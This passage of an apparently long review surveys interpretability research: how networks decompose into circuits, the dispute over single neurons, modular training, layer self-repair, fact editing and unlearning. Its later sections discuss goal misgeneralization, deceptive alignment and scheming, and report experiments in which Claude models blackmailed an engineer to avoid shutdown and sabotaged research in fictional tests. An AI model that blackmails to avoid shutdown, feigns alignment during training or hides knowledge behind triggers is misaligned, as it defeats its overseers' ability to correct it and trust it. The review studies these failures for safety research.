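The method weakens all the pieces at once, which helps it detect redundant paths. In the earlier case of two paths that each add 3 points when the model needs only 2, removing either path alone doesn't change the output. But if both have an importance of 0, the method will sometimes shrink them to a fifth of their strength together, leaving only 1.2 points. This changes the output, so the method has to rate at least one of them as important.

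These first papers recovered known mechanisms in toy models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs, 2025) applied decomposition to transformers. It recovered the two-step induction circuit in a small model and found pieces of GPT-2 for topics such as golf and basketball. The induction result shows that the method can separate the steps of a chain, not just parallel circuits.

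Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, points out that a newer method, VPD, found fewer live pieces in a model's MLPs than the MLPs have neurons. If the MLPs were computing many more functions than they have neurons, one would expect more pieces than neurons. The result isn't decisive, because the number of pieces depends on how strongly the method favours using few of them.

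Researchers also have to work out which pieces belong together. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, argues that the field has no settled way to tell where one circuit ends and another begins, and suggests looking for things that training selects together. Until the field settles on a definition, two researchers could agree on a network's pieces but disagree about how many modules it has.

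### The dispute over single neurons

Parameter decomposition, like the feature dictionaries behind attribution graphs, assumes that neurons are the wrong units of analysis. The usual reason is that many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things. The standard explanation for this is *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping sets of neurons.

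In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that that view, which he had helped to establish, was mostly wrong. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* treats each neuron as having two *poles*, one for positive activity and one for negative. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he writes, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

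Cammarata thinks that most neurons that appear to mix unrelated features got that way by developing during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it responded to unrelated things.

The essay also revisits InceptionV1, the image classifier that supplied the best-known examples of superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After some standard improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. When Cammarata trained smaller versions, their neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, whereas superposition predicts that a smaller network would combine unrelated things.

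The percentages are less firm than they look because, as Cammarata says, they depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. The essay calls itself a working hypothesis, and it met strong resistance. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks it uses the word "readable" too loosely. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton believes researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure doesn't directly conflict with the 90%, since someone could know what most neurons respond to and still understand very little of what the model does with them.

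In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) published better measurements in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done through Anthropic's fellowship programme. They looked at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

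In Goodfire's own follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given written descriptions of the neurons, another model could tell with 95% accuracy which passages activate a neuron and which are random text.

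In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous inneratom-ai repeated the first of these tests on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. That result may not carry over to the model Goodfire used, because the choice of expert there depends much less on the token itself, and inneratom-ai hasn't yet run the check on it.

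The evidence now favours neurons as useful units, at least in MLPs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, finding that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as learned feature dictionaries do. But 286,000 neurons for one token is a lot to read, even if each has a clear description.

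### Why tidy neurons don't make a modular algorithm

Having neurons that are easy to describe is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to have modules. If someone built the hash function SHA-256 out of neurons that each compute one logical operation on a few bits, every neuron would have a short, exact description, but the algorithm would be as tangled as before. The a + b and a − b neurons are the reverse case, since each neuron mixes a and b even though the two quantities are separable.

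Shone and Dunlap describe a milder example, a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output is easy to describe, but removing it to make the model forget the program might also weaken the model's knowledge of the Gospel, so the neuron doesn't belong to a module for either fact.

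Modularity depends on the connections, and the work on interference weights suggests that these can be misleading even when the units are clear. The neuron counts also don't measure serial depth, because a neuron with a single function could be one rule in a bag of heuristics or one step in a long serial computation.

### Charging for long connections

If ordinary training doesn't reliably produce modules, researchers can change the training. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) gave every neuron a position in space and made long connections expensive. They call the method *brain-inspired modular training* and describe it in *Seeing is Believing*. The loss is

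L = L_task + λ Σ dᵢⱼ |wᵢⱼ|

where wᵢⱼ is the weight between neurons i and j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.001, a weight of 2 costs 0.002 if the neurons are one unit apart and 0.01 if they are five units apart. The longer connection survives only if the network's task loss would rise by more than 0.01 without it.

Neurons that work together can start out far apart, and gradient descent can't move them. The method therefore sometimes swaps two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, if that lowers the penalty. The swap doesn't change what the network computes.

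When the formulas had independent parts, the networks split into groups that are visible in a simple drawing of the connections. Accuracy fell only slightly, but the tasks were small, and nobody has shown that the method gives comparable results in a large language model.

In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks on a set of cognitive tasks with shared parts. Ordinary training was enough to produce groups of neurons with similar functions, but the groups weren't strongly connected internally. With the distance penalty, neurons with similar functions also ended up close together and connected to one another. These networks balanced performance and sparsity better than networks with an ordinary penalty on large weights.

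### Transformers with almost no connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

To measure the benefit, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with every other component fixed at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss on general code.

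The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. An early MLP produces two signals, one for the presence of any quotation mark and one for its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. The circuit is a short serial chain with two parallel signals in its first step, so sparse weights made the parts easier to separate without making the computation shallow.

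Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. This is partly because current chips are built for dense matrices and gain little from scattered zeros. At a fixed model size, extra sparsity made circuits simpler but the model less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same improved this trade-off, but they had not found a way to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

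### Sending data to chosen weights

A third approach fixes in advance where a network will store something. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) use all the weights in the forward pass but control which ones each example can change. For a passage about virology, for example, they can set the gradient to zero everywhere except in a reserved part of the network, and can delete that part later.

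The labels don't have to be complete. Once the reserved weights have learned some virology, they also become active on unlabelled virology passages and reduce the loss there, so the other weights have less to learn from those passages. Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*, and it makes use of the greedy tendency of training.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a refined version in *Beyond Data Filtering*, using a model trained on English Wikipedia with biology as the reserved subject. When some of the labels were wrong, removing the reserved weights gave a better trade-off between losing biology and keeping everything else than filtering biology articles out of the training data. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many steps of further training as it did after RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model. The model learned general knowledge slightly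 more slowly, a loss equivalent to a few percent of the training compute.

Reserving part of a network for what it learns from labelled data takes far less compute than training with sparse weights, but it also achieves less. The training does not make the contents of the reserved part any easier to understand, and they could be one simple algorithm or a thousand tangled rules.

### When modules arise without a penalty

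Networks often need an added incentive in training to form modules, because the task loss is the same for a modular network and a tangled one that give the same answers. Separation also restricts many weights. If a layer of 100 neurons feeds another of 100 and the two divide into equal halves, 5,000 of the 10,000 weights between them have to stay near zero. Gradient descent starts with random values for all the weights and will use any that lower the loss even slightly. The need for a penalty therefore shows that ordinary training does little to favor modularity. Modular solutions can still perform well, as suggested by the fact that the distance penalty and routing reduce performance only slightly.

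Some conditions do favour modules. The classic demonstration used simulated evolution instead of gradient descent. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved logic circuits with four inputs to compute

(x XOR y) AND (z XOR w)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. With this goal fixed, the circuits that evolved were usually tangled. The researchers then switched the goal back and forth every 20 generations, with OR in place of AND. Now the circuits developed a separate module for each XOR, because a circuit built that way needs only a small change at the end to meet the new goal. Switching between goals with no parts in common did not have this effect.

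Neural networks also need a task with separable parts to develop specialized modules. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built networks from two groups of neurons with few connections between them. This structure alone didn't make the groups specialize unless the separation was extreme. The groups specialized only when features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and they did so more readily when the network had few resources.

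Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) derived a more exact condition in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*. They studied networks in which neural activity can't be negative and is penalized. Suppose a and b both range from −1 to 1. A neuron that represents a alone needs a baseline of 1 to keep its activity from going negative. A neuron that represents a + b needs a baseline of 2 if both variables can be at their lowest together, but only 1 if their sum never falls below −1. The penalty therefore favors mixing the variables when some combinations of values never occur, and separate neurons when all combinations occur.

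Ordinary text meets these conditions for some abilities and not for others. A passage about golf rarely requires chemistry, and the next passage may require chemistry but not golf, so the need for each subject varies separately, much as the parts of Kashtan and Alon's goals did. Both passages require grammar. We might therefore expect a language model's knowledge of particular topics to separate more easily than the general skills it uses on nearly every token. This would fit both the golf pieces in GPT-2 and how little is lost by setting biology apart.

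## How the decomposition affects interpretation, editing and generalization

If a model stores its knowledge of golf separately from its knowledge of chemistry, an analyst can study one without the other. Parallel circuits generally offer this advantage, but there may be very many of them. According to inneratom-ai, the largest Gemma 3 model needs hundreds of thousands of neurons for a single token. Researchers often use ablation to find the important neurons, but it gives misleading results when other parts of the network compensate for the ablated neurons.

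### Layers that make up for a missing one

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the importance of each layer in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters. They used two measures on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays. A layer's *direct effect* is what its own output adds to the score of the model's top answer, as read with the logit lens. Its *total effect* is how far that score falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and recompute the later layers.

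For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, because later layers changed what they did. Otherwise it should have been at least as large, since removing a layer also damages whatever later layers build on it. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 began to contribute much more to the answer. Some late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's score also lowered it less after an ablation. For layers in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. If such a layer directly adds 2 points, removing it lowers the final score by only about 0.6, so an analyst who relied on ablation would underestimate the layer's direct effect by a factor of more than three.

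| Ablated layer | Direct effect | Total effect | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Almost none | Large | Later layers build on its output |
| Middle | Large | Much smaller | Later layers compensate |
| Very late | Large | About the same | Few layers remain to respond |

The early layers behave like the first steps of a serial computation. The middle layers are redundant but not strictly parallel. If two circuits didn't use each other's output, removing one wouldn't change the other, and the score would fall by the removed circuit's full direct effect, even if the answer stayed the same. A backup that becomes stronger when another layer fails must therefore receive input that depends on that layer.

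It's odd that a model would learn to survive damage that never occurs when people use it. Earlier researchers suspected the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues guessed that gradient descent sometimes breaks a component during training, which would make backups useful, but they had no evidence for this.

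*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that compensation is already present in the intact model and that ablation only exposes it. For example, suppose one component adds x to the score and a later one always subtracts 0.7x, leaving 0.3x. Setting x to zero removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3x, and it looks as if the network had repaired itself. The component's apparent importance also depends on what the experimenter replaces x with. If x is 10 on this prompt and 4 on average, replacing it with zero lowers the score by 3 points, while replacing it with the average lowers it by 1.8. The paper tests its account in four instruction-tuned models and on a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 Small.

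Counterweights of roughly this kind are common in ordinary training runs too. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine between the two contributions was about −0.2, so if the vectors have the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed accordingly. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%, so it comes from training rather than from the architecture alone.

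A cosine of −0.2 corresponds to an angle of about 102 degrees, which is still close to the 90 degrees between unrelated directions that Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues took as a sign of averaging. But a layer that corrects its neighbour isn't making an independent estimate. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. If so, a feature an analyst finds in one layer's output may be partly gone a layer later. Correction between neighbouring layers can't explain all self-repair, because GPT-2 has backup attention heads but showed no consistent correction of this kind.

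Models also don't recover from every kind of damage. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports self-repair in models that make predictions from tables of data, but one of them, TabPFN 2.5, typically didn't recover from damage to its early layers. This would be expected if the rest of the computation builds on those layers.

To find backups, an experimenter has to remove components together, and 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Stochastic parameter decomposition avoids the full search by random sampling, but the sample can miss a rare combination.

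### When every step of an explanation has to be right

A serial algorithm can have a much shorter description. Long addition, for example, uses the same rule for every column, however many there are. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues understood their Sokoban network's path-extending rule well enough to make it work on a much larger board.

The weakness of a serial explanation is that a mistake at any step can spoil the prediction. Suppose an analyst explains each of ten steps correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the explanation of the whole chain is right only

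0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

of the time. For twenty steps the figure is 36%. To get a ten-step chain right 95% of the time, the analyst would have to explain each step correctly about 99.5% of the time.

If ten explanations are each right on 95% of inputs and all fail on the same inputs, the whole chain is also right 95% of the time, but if no two fail on the same input, it is right only 50% of the time. A chain that repeats one rule is probably closer to 95%, because whatever the analyst has misunderstood about the rule will tend to cause errors at every step for the same inputs.

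Errors in an explanation matter less when the circuits are parallel. If eleven rules all vote for the same answer, and an analyst predicts each vote correctly 95% of the time, again with independent errors, at least six predictions have to be wrong before the analyst gets the majority wrong. This happens about six times in a million. If the rules split six to five, however, one wrong prediction can be enough. Real rules also have unequal weights, and an analyst who misreads one kind of neuron will probably misread many of them.

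A chain also has an advantage for analysts, who can test its intermediate results. When Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal representation of Texas with that of California, they confirmed their account of the second step without relying on the first. An analyst could check each step of a ten-step explanation this way and find the wrong one. The 60% figure therefore applies to a chain when nobody has checked the intermediate steps of its explanation. In a large set of weak rules, changing one rule often has too small an effect for the analyst to tell whether the explanation of that rule was right.

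### Changing a fact that the model stores in several places

Suppose an engineer wants a model to treat Houston as the capital of Texas. She adjusts the weights until the model completes "The capital of Texas is" with "Houston". The model should then also answer "Houston" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. But if it has a direct link from Dallas to Austin, or a second copy of the fact in the upper layers that it uses for two-step questions, it may still answer "Austin".

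Zexuan Zhong and co-workers built the MQuAKE benchmark in 2023 to test edits in this way. Models edited with the methods of the time could usually repeat the edited fact, but they did very badly on questions that used it as one step of a chain. Similarly, the small transformers of He, Zhang and colleagues could soon use a newly taught fact as the first step of a question but not as the second.

Edits are even harder when later layers compensate for them. Suppose the model scores "Austin" 2 points above the next-best answer, and the engineer removes a component that contributes 3 points to that lead. If later layers restore 70% of the loss, the lead falls by only 0.9 points and the answer doesn't change. The engineer can make a larger edit or change more components, but each extra change risks damaging something else.

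Removing knowledge is harder than changing an answer, because every copy must be removed. *Unlearning* methods are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, usually through further training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared published models that had undergone unlearning of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge with the originals, neuron by neuron. They conclude that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. In some cases the mechanism resembles a backdoor, a learned trigger that changes a model's behaviour when certain content appears in the input.

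The greedy account of training suggests why this happens. Unlearning methods generally use gradient descent too, and their loss falls when the model gives wrong or evasive answers on the chosen topic. If 50 components hold parts of a fact, erasing it requires changing many of them, and removing the first few may have little effect because the rest compensate. A single new circuit that recognizes the topic and disrupts the answer lowers the loss immediately. This explanation is unproven, but it fits Shone and Dunlap's earlier finding that making a model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many neurons. It would also help explain why biology knowledge returned much faster after the suppression method RMU than after researchers confined the knowledge to reserved weights and deleted those weights.

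A serial algorithm is easier to edit in one respect, because changing an intermediate result changes everything that follows from it, as the California experiment showed. If the network has redundant copies of a computation, editing only one leaves the edit incomplete. But editing a step that several tasks share can cause side effects. For example, altering one of Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition features to change its arithmetic could also change the years it predicts in citations.

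### Scattered failures and coherent ones

The decomposition also affects how a network fails in situations unlike its training data. A patchwork of heuristics tends to fail on cases its rules don't cover, and these failures may be unrelated. Liu, Ash and colleagues' parity models, for example, failed on totals that were rare in training. An algorithm that works toward one aim can instead remain competent in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Anthropic researchers similarly ask whether AI systems will fail by systematically pursuing unintended goals or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal.

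Researchers call the coherent failure *goal misgeneralization*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known experiment, in which an agent learned a platform game where the reward came from reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so nothing in the training data distinguished getting the coin from going to the end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles. It had kept its skill, but the aim it had learned was closer to "go to the end" than to "get the coin".

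Suppose a patchwork fails in 1% of situations, for unrelated reasons. A tester who tries 300 random situations has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, but correcting it does little to prevent the others. If a system instead has a wrong aim that leads to the same behavior as the right one in all 300 situations, it passes every test. It then fails wherever the two aims lead to different behavior, though a single correction might fix all of those failures.

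The pattern of failure is not enough to identify the mechanism behind it. A heuristic as simple as "go right" produces a coherent wrong aim without any long chain of reasoning. A system that plans toward a wrong aim, perhaps deceptively, is more worrying because it could find new routes to it. Heuristics can also fail systematically. Leela's general preference for safe moves, for example, seems to have led to the same kind of mistake in thousands of positions. Algorithms can fail in scattered ways if they depend on features that are unreliable in different places.

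### How widely alignment training spreads

Alignment training aims to make a model behave as its developers intend. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that this training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. We'd expect roughly this if a model's conduct came from many local rules, because training would adjust the rules for the situations in its examples and leave the others unchanged.

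*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports more detailed experiments. Claude 4 models had sometimes misbehaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

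| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of those explained dilemmas | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on cases like the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests, but not in separate audits that covered a wider range of situations. Training on the advice data did better on one such audit, although the data consisted of ordinary conversations in which the user, not the AI, had to make the difficult choice. It also needed about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of dilemmas resembling the tests.

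Some of these results fit the patchwork picture well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model, was trained on dilemmas like the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone in them, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from that training. A single general rule about good conduct also shouldn't depend on the AI's name, but Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. And after training on documents about its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, a model could answer differently when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe.

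Other results fit less well with the idea that models learn separate rules for different situations. Training on 3 million tokens of advice nearly eliminated misbehaviour when the model acted alone with tools, which would be surprising if separate rules governed the two settings. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though most of this text had little in common with the blackmail test. In experiments on smaller models, the improvements from the constitution documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. At least some of what controls the model's conduct must therefore be shared between very different situations.

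The quality of the examples also made a large difference. The examples in the second and third rows of the table contain the same sort of dilemma and the same good behaviour, but misbehaviour was about five times as common after training on the examples without explanations. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to follow the constitution more closely, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. Poor generalization can therefore come from examples that don't convey the reason for an action, whatever the structure of the network trained on them.

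Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training can adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they were trained on beforehand. As in the coin experiment, the same examples are compatible with more than one aim. Earlier training can determine which aim a model learns, and a test drawn from those examples might not reveal the difference.

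There is also evidence that fixes can generalize broadly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the problems on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and in multi-turn audits. They worked on models up to 4.7 times larger too, but this shows that a training recipe can transfer to another model, which is different from one model's behaviour carrying over to new situations.

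These experiments don't establish that models are patchworks, because they measure only behaviour. A single algorithm could produce the same narrow improvement by checking whether a situation resembles its training examples and acting well only when it does. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to trace what changed inside the model. They could look for one internal variable that controls behaviour in many of the situations, alter it, and see whether the failures disappear together or one at a time. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a full mechanistic explanation for several of their findings.

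### What a worst-case guarantee would need

Someone worried about rare catastrophic failures could reply that the choice between parallel circuits and long algorithms matters less than it seems, because neither provides a guarantee. An explanation always leaves something out, and in the worst case the omitted part determines what the model does. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) argue that current tools, which aim for accurate reconstruction or ease of understanding, can't guarantee anything about what they miss. Dmitry Vaintrob, a co-author, also helped propose the low-hanging fruit prior.

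The worst-case error from ignoring small components can be much larger than the typical error. Suppose an analyst has explained a decision that a model makes by a margin of 2 points, but has ignored 1,000 parallel components that can each shift the score by up to 0.01 in either direction. If the shifts are independent, they mostly cancel, and their total rarely exceeds 1. If they all point the same way, they can add up to 10 and reverse the decision. In a chain, a single small omission can also reverse it, because if each of ten steps doubles any error in its input, an initial error of 0.01 grows to about 10.

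Nikankin and colleagues' arithmetic circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96, but a high average doesn't rule out prompts on which the effects of components outside the circuit happen to add up. An adversary could search for such a prompt, and training could make these effects add up without anyone intending it.

Greenspan and colleagues want to prove that, given a simplified description of a network, changes confined to the details it omits can't alter a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. They hope to get such bounds by adapting *renormalisation*, a set of methods physicists use to remove fine detail from a theory step by step while keeping track of its influence at larger scales. For instance, one can predict a gas's pressure without following every molecule. But only some physical systems allow such a clean separation between scales, and it isn't known whether trained networks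 do. The paper is a research proposal, and Greenspan and colleagues expect the first rigorous results in toy models and under restricted conditions.

The largest interpretability teams have moved toward shorter-term goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it can measure progress. Lindsey reports a similar shift at Anthropic, from decomposing a whole network into interpretable parts to work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating what caused particular incidents. A partial explanation is often enough to make progress on one incident, because the investigator only needs to find what mattered in that case, whereas a safety guarantee would have to cover cases nobody has seen.

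## Hidden serial reasoning, learned planning and the readable chain of thought

A system that plans toward a wrong aim is most dangerous if it plans well and nobody can see the plan. Long plans usually take many dependent steps, so a training bias toward shallow circuits would make such a system less likely. A limit on serial depth would also restrict planning inside the network and force longer reasoning into text that people can read. Safety researchers have based a separate argument on each point.

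### When training produces an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer, and *learned optimization* occurs when the network it trains is one too. The network's objective may then differ from the training loss, since the two only have to agree on the training data.

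Good behaviour alone doesn't reveal a search, because a large set of tuned heuristics could behave the same way. Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to predict which of the two training will favour. They measure optimization in bits, each of which halves the set of candidate policies. Suppose training supplies P bits, and the network will face N situations that each need a completely different policy. Building a network that can do x bits of search for itself uses up f(x) of the bits, and training spreads the rest over the N situations. The total for each situation is

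(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P = 1,000 and a 10-bit search takes 200 bits to build. With 10 situations, a network that uses only heuristics gets 100 bits per situation, while one that also searches gets 80 + 10 = 90. With 100 situations, the heuristics-only network gets 10 bits per situation and the searching network gets 8 + 10 = 18. The two are equal at f(x)/x = 20 situations. A learned search therefore helps more as the environment becomes more varied.

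Gradient descent won't necessarily find one. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it needs a path along which performance improves almost all the way, and much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it helps at all, which is the partial-credit problem again. They expect a penalty on description length to favour learned optimizers, since one short search routine can replace a long list of policies. They expect a penalty on computing time to disfavour them, since ready-made heuristics run faster. They also conjecture, speculatively, that the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can never be an optimizer. Memory weakens the time penalty by letting a network continue a calculation from one step to the next, as the Sokoban network does when it circles at the start of a level.

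### Why speed might count against a deceptive model

A *deceptively aligned* model behaves well during training to protect a goal of its own that it will pursue later. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2022) compares such a model with one that has the goal its developers intended, assuming that both have the same knowledge of the world and the same search procedure. The developers' goal may take a lot of information to specify. The deceptive model can have any simple long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and work out from its knowledge of training that it should do as the developers want for now. A simplicity prior therefore favours the deceptive model, while a speed prior favours the model with the intended goal, because the deceptive one needs at least a couple of extra reasoning steps.

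Hubinger doesn't expect a preference for speed to prevail. He argues that developers keep building larger models because more computation improves results, and a strong preference for speed would work against that. His other evidence is an experiment with translation models of different sizes, in which the smallest models that fitted the training data did worst on new text. But that experiment varied the width of the models' internal representations, so it is evidence about total computation and doesn't show whether a preference for few *serial* steps would hurt generalization.

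Ordinary training also probably lacks a speed prior of the relevant kind. A standard transformer runs every layer on every token, so an algorithm gains nothing by finishing early. As Hubinger acknowledges, depth limits the number of serial steps, but training doesn't penalize using them. Extra reasoning hurts performance only if it takes layers or neurons away from the task. The greedy argument gives a different reason to expect shallow circuits, which is that they are easier for training to find. It counts against deception only if the intermediate steps toward deception don't lower the loss.

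*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* is more hopeful, and argues that a well-tuned speed prior can largely prevent deception that arises because training favors the simplest objective. Deception could still arise from the path that training takes, but developers might be able to prevent this by getting early training right, before the model is capable of deception.

### Ten steps in a thousand layers

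In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) puts the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed AIs that are sophisticated enough to scheme. A schemer has to work out that it should do well in training, and keep checking whether it is time to act on its real goal. It also has to hide any sabotage it commits in the meantime. The amount of computation this extra reasoning takes can partly be calculated.

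Carlsmith estimates the extra computation needed for the first of these tasks alone. He considers a network with 1,000 layers and just under 10,000 serial steps, in which the decision to do well in training takes ten steps and must finish before work on the task can begin. The decision then uses about 0.1% of the computation. The saving from a simpler goal seems much smaller. If representing a concept such as honesty takes a millionth of the network's parameters, a schemer that does without it saves 0.0001% of them. Carlsmith concludes that the extra computation probably outweighs the gain in simplicity, though he calls the calculation hazy.

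The result depends heavily on what counts as a step. Ten thousand steps in 1,000 layers is ten steps per layer, so Carlsmith's schemer makes its whole decision within a single layer. Kohli and colleagues' small looped transformers needed about two layers just to look up each fact in a chain. At that rate, the decision would take up a much larger share of the layers, especially in a network with 96 layers, like GPT-3.

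| Assumption | Used by the decision | Share of serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ten elementary steps, 1,000 layers | 10 of 10,000 steps | 0.1% |
| Ten steps of two layers each, 1,000 layers | 20 of 1,000 layers | 2% |
| Ten steps of two layers each, 96 layers | 20 of 96 layers | 21% |

A 21% penalty would be large enough to affect training. In tests of reasoning without written steps, models from late 2025 did no better than chance on chains of four facts recalled from memory, which also suggests that ten dependent steps were too many for them.

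But this reasoning may not slow a schemer down on every pass. A wide network could do it in parallel with the task, or the model could store the conclusion "do well in training" in its weights and skip the reasoning. The stored conclusion would take up parameters, and Carlsmith notes that training might then keep it and discard the goal that led to it, leaving a model that simply tries to do well. Training may also be too imprecise for differences of 0.1% or less to matter. Carlsmith thinks larger influences, such as when developers stop training, could easily outweigh both the slowdown and the simplicity gain.

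### Planning built up gradually, or written down

Even a strictly greedy process could produce a deceptive planner if every stage were useful. In the scenario Hubinger considers most likely when the path of training matters, the model first learns to plan because planning helps with its tasks, and it also learns how its training works. Gradient descent then only has to extend the time horizon of a goal the model already has. The model pursues the longer-term goal with its existing planning ability, and performance improves at once because it now uses everything it knows about what its developers reward.

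Robert Kirk objected in a comment on Hubinger's post that this last change may not be small, because the model must already be able to plan over the long term. He also suggested that once a model represents the training objective accurately, pointing its goal directly at that objective might be just as easy. Kirk and Hubinger disagree about which small change comes last, but neither relies on gradient descent finding a whole planner all at once. The theorems on learning deep functions support the idea of gradual construction, but nobody knows whether real training rewards each step on a path to deception.

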